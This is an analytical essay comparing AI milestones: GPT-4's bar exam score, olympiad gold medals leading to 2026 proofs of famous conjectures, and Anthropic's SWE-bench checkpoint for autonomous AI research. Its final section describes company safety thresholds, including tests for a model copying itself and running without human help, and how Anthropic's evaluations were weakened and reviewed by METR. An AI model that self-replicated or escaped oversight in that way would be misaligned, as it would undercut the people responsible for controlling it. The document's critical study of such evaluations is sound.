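In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The result became the model's best-known success. Law graduates in most of the United States have to pass the bar exam before they can practise, so it was designed for people, unlike the test that CheXNet's makers devised to compare software with radiologists.

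### A milestone mostly after the event

Few people had said beforehand what a pass would mean. In 2011, when IBM's Watson computer was making its debut on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the company's general counsel, Robert Weber, was "pretty sure it would do quite well in a multistate bar exam". ABA Journal's *Watson Computer, Making 'Jeopardy' Debut, Could Do Associate Research, IBM GC Says* reports that Weber also said the technology would never be able to replace lawyers, so he evidently did not think a pass would threaten the profession.

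Researchers in several countries later built systems to take bar exams. Bommarito and Katz (2022) noted in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that these systems had mixed results even after a lot of training for the particular exam. In December 2022 they tried GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model with no such training, on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. With the best prompt, which asked the model to rank its top three answers, GPT-3.5 scored 50.3%, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time.

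Bommarito and Katz wrote that a model could well pass the bar exam "within the next 0-18 months". GPT-4 did so less than three months later, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2023), a legal blog, observed that the low end of the estimate had proved accurate. The forecast was excellent, though they had already heard anecdotes about GPT-4. They predicted only the date, and did not say that a model able to pass would soon be able to do a lawyer's work.

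Katz recalls in Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning* that after the December paper, sceptics told him AI would eventually pass the multiple-choice part of the exam but never the essays.

Most of the larger claims appeared when the result was announced. Bucerius Law School, where Katz has a post, published a statement that the exam "demonstrates the kind of skills that lawyers need in the real world". Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder of the legal software company Casetext, told LawNext (2023) that GPT-4 signaled "a new age in the practice of law".

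### How GPT-4 took the exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, takes 12 hours over two days and has a maximum score of 400. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, the six essay questions 120, and the two performance tests 80. In the performance tests, candidates draft a document such as a legal memo using only the papers supplied. The pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state.

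OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on the bar exam as 298. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the exam, published a total of 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024): 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. An early version of ChatGPT scored 213.

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), which students also find hardest. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for the questions and reported that they were not in it.

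The written half was harder to score. Two of the paper's four authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers, debating each mark and comparing GPT-4's work with "good" answers that state bars had published. The essays and the performance tests each averaged 4.2 out of 6. Other lawyers who saw samples gave the same marks or higher. The team made the task slightly easier by giving GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, with light rewording.

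The points for written work are proportional to the marks, so 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, gives 140 out of 200 points. Real bar examiners rescale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores. In a real sitting, 4.2 could therefore have been worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how the other candidates did.

Two of the paper's authors also worked for Casetext, which was already selling a product based on GPT-4. This is a reason to have the grading checked independently.

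### One score, four rankings

OpenAI never explained how it arrived at the top 10% figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, looked for the figure's most likely source. An Illinois chart for the February 2019 exam put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, meaning 90% of candidates scored lower.

Most people first take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters tend to score much lower, so the same score ranks higher in February than in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups. The table shows GPT-4's approximate percentile in each, with the essays and performance tests combined as written work.

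| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and points are the same in every row. Only the people it is compared with have changed.

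The last two rows are estimates, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. First-time candidates average 287.6 points, and Martínez's figures imply a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of about 35. If scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's position is:

(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations above average

About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point. About 31% lies below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing the people who failed takes 31 out of every 100 candidates from the group, all of whom GPT-4 had beaten:

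(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th, but his table shows that the 48th corresponds to a score of 300.

GPT-4 easily beat the pass mark, which is all that matters for whether it would have qualified for a licence. The last row gives the closest comparison with lawyers, and it suggests that about 85% of new lawyers would have done better on written work. But it compares GPT-4 with lawyers on the day of their exam, before they have any experience. Martínez also acknowledges that candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they can do.

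GPT-3.5 also ranks lower, at the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates compared with about the 10th in OpenAI's report. The improvement between the two models was therefore about as dramatic as OpenAI had said.

### Did it really score 298?

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, repeating the test 50 times and getting an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Scores varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

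Martínez has more serious doubts about the written half. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question and practise on a set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on the marks. Katz and his co-author had no such guide or training, and they knew which answers came from GPT-4. Nobody knows what marks the "good" answers they used for comparison had received. GPT-4 had also done badly on some other writing exams, including one in English literature, where it ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

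These faults probably didn't change the overall result. GPT-4 could have lost 28 of its 140 points for written work and still reached 270. Its ranking is much less secure, because many candidates have similar scores. Losing 9 points would have moved its written work from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

### Why an exam for people can mislead about a machine

A bar exam tests a small sample of what lawyers do. This is reasonable for people, because someone who passes has usually also learned at law school to look up a case, follow a long argument and notice when a client has left something out.

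A language model acquires its skills differently from a person, so passing the bar exam is much weaker evidence that it has the other skills a lawyer needs. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text. Martínez points out that this makes the exam effectively open-book for the model, while people have to take it from memory. He also notes that the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and that answering multiple-choice questions is not a lawyer's usual work. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, similarly concludes that a single pass is little evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems.

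Examiners also have little reason to test for mistakes that candidates hardly ever make. A law graduate may forget the name of a case, but very few would invent one, with a reference number, and cite it to a judge. Language models did this, and no section of the exam would have caught it. The matches between Go programs and champions had a similar gap, because no champion would have tried the ring-shaped attacks that beat KataGo.

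The result did provide some useful information, mostly through the performance tests. These are set in an imaginary state, and candidates must apply the law in the supplied papers even where it differs from real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to apply the law it had learned in training instead, and were surprised that it mostly did not. Because drafting a memo from a file of documents is a large part of a junior lawyer's work, the pass was good evidence that software could help with such work, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a case.

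Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, has used the bar exam as an example of a poor milestone. Newer benchmarks consist of complete work tasks from many professions, which should make a high score easier to interpret.

### Invented cases

The exam had missed the problem of invented cases, which reached the courts within three months. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

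Specialised legal research tools find real documents first and base their answers on them, which reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested several of these tools and found that they hallucinated, or gave false or unsupported answers, 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since the study appeared in 2025, so the rates are probably lower now.

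Legal AI tools still make errors, however. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, the legal research assistant that Casetext had built on GPT-4. The court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies can make errors, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

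The number of decisions per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had only 117 by the time of Robert's article. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. That is plausible, but part of the fall may disappear, because he will probably find more decisions from the recent quarters. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database had only 712 at the end of 2025, so he must have found more than 200 of the older decisions later.

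The database also can't show how often AI makes such mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. Vaquill AI counted 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Those totals are tiny for a profession of more than a million people, and lawyers' use of AI was also growing quickly.

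Fake cases are among the easier mistakes to catch, since anyone can look up a citation. Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that harm the client in less obvious ways. A court may never mention these arguments, so they would not appear in the database, and a fall in fake citations would not show that harmful arguments were becoming rarer.

### Lawyers using AI and AI replacing lawyers

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. Hicks cites two industry surveys. In one, most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In the other, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they did, up from 80% a year earlier. Ropes & Gray, a large firm, gives its junior lawyers 400 hours to learn AI, according to a LawFuel headline (*Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI*, 2026). The surveys don't show how much of their work people do with these tools.

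The exam result came too late to predict this change. LawNext reported that Casetext had launched CoCounsel before the result came out, so lawyers could already pay to use GPT-4 when OpenAI announced that the model had passed.

To do a lawyer's job, an AI would have to take responsibility for a client's case from start to finish. In the cases above, the court held the lawyer who signed the filing responsible for it. Katz and colleagues recommended this kind of arrangement, with a person checking the output, because GPT-4 could still invent sources, misread facts or ignore ethical rules.

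People who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, may come closest to using AI in place of one. By Vaquill AI's count, they account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59%. They have the same tools as lawyers but usually lack the training to recognise a bad answer, and a model that could do a lawyer's job would not need a trained person to check its work.

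Employment figures show little sign so far that AI is replacing lawyers. *Preview of the Class of 2024 Employment and Salary Outcomes* (Gray, Taylor and Poulis, 2025) reports that 93.4% of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 found jobs, the highest rate on record. FindLaw reports a rate of 92.8% for 2025 graduates. Total employment in American legal services, which includes support staff, rose by 1.8% in the year to July 2026.

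Some hiring figures are warning signs for new lawyers. According to LSAC, which runs the law school admission test, private firms hired over 940 fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2024, with the biggest drop at the largest firms. The number of students in summer programmes, from which large firms recruit, has fallen sharply over two years.

But it is too soon to blame AI for all of this. The class of 2025 was smaller than the previous one, so private firms hired a larger share of it even though they hired fewer graduates. Firms had also begun to cut their summer programmes by 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Record-setting employment rate for class of 2024 law grads comes with asterisk*. They usually recruit for these programmes the year before, so they probably planned the first cuts when few of them had much experience with AI.

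The clearest fall is among support staff, with paralegal vacancies down by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). Vacancies are an imperfect measure, because firms also advertise less when staff stay longer. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if AI were taking over routine tasks while lawyers remained responsible for the results. That would resemble the early effect of machine translation on translators.

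### The five dates

The dates below are for legal research and drafting by software able to pass the exam. The declaration is Bommarito and Katz's forecast, although they did not say what larger change a pass would signal. The benchmark date is when GPT-4 passed under unofficial grading, which is accepted here because the margin was so wide. Broad use means that lawyers use the software as an assistant. The last row would be blank if broad use meant AI doing a lawyer's job, which is closer to the standard used for radiology, where software had to read scans in a radiologist's place.

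| Date | Bar exam |
|---|---|
| Declared | December 2022 (no target named) |
| Demonstrated | March 2023 |
| Benchmark passed | March 2023 |
| First paid use | By March 2023 |
| Broad use | By 2026 (as an assistant) |

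## Mathematics competitions

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), like the bar exam, is a test designed for people. Each year the world's best school mathematicians spend two days on six problems worth 7 points each. After AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt cautioned that contest problems are very different from professional work. A similar caution about the bar exam would have been right. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

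### What people expected a gold medal to show

The IMO Grand Challenge, which Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research helped found in 2019, was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO. Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and would have to answer with a proof that a computer could check in about ten minutes. This was meant to avoid arguments about marking.

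Selsam told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that the olympiad represented the hardest problems that "smart people can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". The magazine wrote that an AI that excelled there would have matched an important dimension of human cognition. Selsam (2019) wrote on a Lean discussion forum that another reason for choosing the olympiad was that no existing approach to AI was clearly capable of winning. That criterion rules out known shortcuts, though in 1950 chess had also seemed beyond the reach of search methods.

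A second milestone used easier problems. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving with the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published 12,500 problems from school competitions and described this kind of problem solving as "beyond the capabilities of computers". The best model at the time got 6.9% of them right. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-creator of the benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score each summer until 2025. They expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress, and the forecasts led him to expect faster progress in AI generally over those four years.

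The most precise statement of what a gold medal would show came from a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, and they looked for a prediction that would distinguish their views. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

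Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. He gave transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and said that a gold might raise this to 40%. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio:

odds before = 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.33

odds after = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

likelihood ratio = 0.67 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 2

They also imply what he should have concluded from four years without a gold. If the chance of a gold was 8%, the probability of transformative AI by 2040 would have fallen only slightly:

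(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.24

Christiano considered a gold medal moderately strong evidence and its absence almost no evidence. After a gold, he would have put the chance of a very sudden jump in AI's abilities at 50%, up from 30%. A silver would not have changed his mind. He thought the bet was weak evidence about the deeper nature of intelligence, because it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

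### From school problems to gold

On 30 June 2022, the date the first MATH forecast was for, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected the score to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

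By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). An olympiad gold medallist had scored about 90%. However, systems in 2022 were worse at recognising images altered to fool them than Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted.

Olympiad problems are harder than those in MATH and require a full proof. In early 2022 OpenAI described its system as "still very far from best-student performance", and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected an AI to win a gold medal in late 2032. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a median forecast of 35 years for the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The first medal-level Olympiad result came in July 2024, and two gold-level results followed a year later.

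| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Time | Up to three days on a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Language | Formal, after people translated the problems | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Graders | Two former gold medallists | Three former medallists, for OpenAI | The olympiad's own graders |

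Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Joseph Myers graded Google DeepMind's solutions in 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that they used the olympiad's marking rules, but the system took up to three days on a problem, which no student is allowed. Scientific American notes that outsiders also found it hard to judge how far the methods would generalise, because DeepMind took more than a year to publish them in a journal.

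The 2025 systems worked under conditions much closer to those students face. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model read the official problems, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Both companies' systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, and so scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

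A jury member of another elite contest had anticipated this in a comment on Christiano's 2022 post, pointing out that in a lucky year, a program built for contests might score 35 without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Such a program would have resembled Deep Blue, with special methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation. But Wei said OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task, which made the result a better sign of what the model could do elsewhere.

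Christiano conceded the bet. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although he too had committed only to a probability well below 50%. Neither result met the Grand Challenge's rules, which required proofs in Lean and a publicly released system. Christiano had also said he would change his views less if the AI could not solve the hardest problem, so by his own account the ratio was somewhat below 2. His target date of 2040 is still far off.

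### From contest problems to famous ones

At first, the gold medals seemed to lead to little. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. It could sometimes solve one of the lesser-known problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but problems listed as open were not always difficult. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking these problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, partly because people found solutions that were already years old.

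That explanation does not fit the results of 2026. In May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, exactly a year after OpenAI announced its gold, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had been verified by the next morning in London.

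In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that this can happen when the fluid is acted on by a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports controversy over the result, but the proof is correct.

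On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another of the seven prize problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

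The table shows the lead time in months from each contest result to three of these proofs.

| Contest result | Unit distance, May 2026 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Riemann, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH, June 2022 | 47 | 50 | 53 |
| Olympiad silver, July 2024 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

None of the three declarations named famous open problems as its target, so saying that the olympiad predicted these proofs risks choosing the prediction after the result, as with Go and AlphaFold. In this case, though, Litt did raise the question beforehand. On the day of OpenAI's gold, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", which Willison also quotes.

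### How contests differ from research

Litt had good reasons for his view. Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also listed obstacles that might prevent AI from doing research on its own, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, though he said some or all of them might soon be solved. But in January 2026 he still judged that AI could do mathematics at about the level of a contest problem, and The Algorithmic Bridge says this judgement was obsolete by May.

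The difference in time mattered less than it seemed to, because OpenAI ran many agents in parallel. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they used 880,000 hours of machine time, or about 100 years.

Other results needed much less computing. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The time a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to the time it takes a machine. Litt had told Epoch AI in January that he did not much like human time as a measure of difficulty.

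Contest scores were a poor guide to how reliably AI would solve research problems, however. The gold-level systems solved five of six olympiad problems, or 83%. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, and OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of those results, which lowers the rate to 6%. According to a comment published by Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of 50 problems, also 6%, on a separate benchmark of open research problems as of August.

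Mathematicians can tolerate a high failure rate from an AI system because a theorem needs to be proved only once, whereas a driverless car that failed on nine trips out of ten would be useless.

The evidence is against the general explanation that AI found a shortcut, as chess programs did. A single counterexample disproves a general statement, and a computer might find one by trying many candidates without much insight. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

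Some of the proofs also used known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's system used it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. Strong olympiad contestants also reuse known techniques, though they have far fewer to choose from.

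### Computer-checked proof

High failure rates are tolerable only if someone can easily tell correct proofs from wrong ones. A human referee may take months to check a difficult paper, so a system that produced ten wrong proofs for every right one would soon leave referees with more than they could check.

Lean largely solves this problem. A person or an AI states the theorem precisely in Lean, then writes a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already in Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how, so readers don't need to trust the AI. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for proofs that pass. This removes one of Litt's obstacles, unclear rewards, for any problem that people can state in Lean.

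The Grand Challenge's 2019 rules included machine checking of proofs. The gold-level systems of 2025 did not use it, but it returned in 2026. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems at a reported total cost of $2,000. Each came with a machine-checkable certificate, according to a Forbes report quoted by Slashdot. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Someone reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it, but the Lean community certified it the next day.

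Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may answer a different question. Complete certificates accompanied 42% of OpenAI's October results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

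Most professions have nothing like Lean. No program can certify that a legal argument serves the client or that a diagnosis is correct, so a similar success rate would be much less useful there. The olympiad was a good sign of progress in mathematics partly because software can check proofs, and a gold medal gave much less information about other kinds of intellectual work.

### Solving problems and understanding them

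Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

The medallists wrote that when people solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the work until it could go into a textbook. If an AI can produce a correct proof that nobody understands, a solved problem is a weaker sign of understanding than it used to be. The medallists also warned that companies were rushing to announce solutions without properly crediting earlier work, and that mass-producing solutions could damage how mathematicians pass on ideas and train students.

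The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not all mathematicians agreed with it, and Gowers publicly declined to sign. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He points out that the human-made classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

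Events since the first big results give each side some support. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted OpenAI's method for disproving the unit distance conjecture to disprove another major conjecture a week later, so people can learn from an AI's proof quickly. A proof of 250,000 pages is much harder to understand. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed a much shorter version that appeared five days after the original, but it is still 76,000 lines of code.

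In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. He expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, unless people were content to leave that work to AI as well.

### The five dates

The dates below are for solving problems at the level of an olympiad gold medallist. OpenAI's result counts as the demonstration, because OpenAI arranged its own grading, and DeepMind's officially graded result counts as the benchmark. The date for first paid use is the latest possible one, because Litt said in the January 2026 podcast (also available from Epoch AI) that basically every leading model had by then reached gold on the most recent olympiad.

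Broad use means mathematicians use AI in at least a tenth of their papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. For some of those papers, mathematicians may have used AI only for writing or finding references, so a stricter definition would give a later date for broad use.

| Date | Mathematics competitions |
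|---|---|
| Declared | 2019 |
| Demonstrated | July 2025 |
| Benchmark passed | July 2025 |
| First paid use | By January 2026 |
| Broad use | By August 2026 (as an assistant) |

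## Software tasks and company safety thresholds

In their safety policies, AI companies name in advance capabilities that would make their models more dangerous, choose a test for each one, and commit to stronger safeguards if a model passes. Nobody had made such a commitment for when an AI reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, calling it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the standard for existing models, while ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in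 place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

### The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

One of Anthropic's concerns was that AI able to do AI research might speed up its own development faster than people could manage the risks. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic (2024) set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically accelerate progress. Both are hard to test, so Anthropic added a lower checkpoint that is easier to test. A model would reach it by completing, without help, "a wide range" of programming tasks that take people two to eight hours.

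Failing the checkpoint was enough to show that a model was below the higher threshold, because a model that cannot do an afternoon's programming cannot do a researcher's whole job. Passing would show much less, since a researcher also has to choose what to work on and keep a project going for weeks.

Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It also promised to publish an update, specify the safeguards for the higher threshold in more detail, and start testing for that threshold directly. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a given threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

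The checkpoint was already a weaker version of an earlier rule. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help were enough for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that during the policy's first year, it replaced the tasks the policy had named for testing autonomy with ones it believed were better, without revising the policy.

### How SWE-bench works

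Anthropic took its main test for the checkpoint from SWE-bench, a public benchmark released by academic researchers in October 2023. Each task is a real problem reported in a Python project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes its own change. Grading is automatic, and nobody reads the code. The model gets credit only if its change passes all the tests that failed before the human fix and breaks none of the tests that already passed.

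In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Most later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human engineers had confirmed were solvable, so they are not strictly comparable with that first figure. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* traces the scores of Anthropic's models on the Verified set from 22.0% to 81.4% in February 2026. Gains had slowed from at least 9 points per model to less than 4, and Keenable's headline was that "the climb got hard". Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.9%, according to hugobowne's *SWE-bench*.

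Scores this high no longer distinguish well between the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the Verified set in February 2026, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training.

For the checkpoint, Anthropic used only the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, and a model had to solve more than half of them on average.

| Model | Date | Hard tasks solved | Needed more than |
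|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 22.5 |

Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the whole Verified set but 47% of these hard tasks. The overall score mostly reflected short tasks, which made up more than 90% of the benchmark.

### No clear date

In May 2025 the checkpoint had a second test, in which a model wrote a program to find near-duplicate lines in a file. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did this well enough in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33%, which was above the 20% threshold. Opus 4 passed this test but failed SWE-bench. Anthropic stopped using the near-duplicate test to rule out the capability, leaving SWE-bench as the only test.

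In February 2026 Anthropic said in its system card for Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results, that the company had made the preparations the checkpoint required. Opus 4.6 was still just short of the bar, and the card gave no date for a model reaching the checkpoint.

Mythos Preview almost certainly reached Anthropic's checkpoint by April 2026, but Anthropic had dropped the checkpoint from its policy by then. The model scored 93.9%, which means it failed about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if half of those failures were among the 45 hard tasks, it would have solved about 30 of the 45.

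The safeguards were in place in time, since Anthropic had activated ASL-3 security about eleven months earlier, in May 2025. The checkpoint was only partly responsible, because Anthropic activated them then out of concern about biological weapons.

### Relying on a staff survey

As models approached the checkpoint, Anthropic also had to test for the higher threshold, and its automated tests soon stopped being useful. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which these tests could easily rule out the threshold. In one test, models had to make machine-learning code run faster. With an experimental set-up, Opus 4.6 made the code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic equated 300 times as fast with 40 hours of expert work.

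Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking its staff. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 of them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if given three months of tool improvements. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 now believed the model met the threshold.

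METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. The most sceptical answer respondents could give was a chance below 50%, so the risk could be substantial even if they all chose it. Anthropic had followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing anyone.

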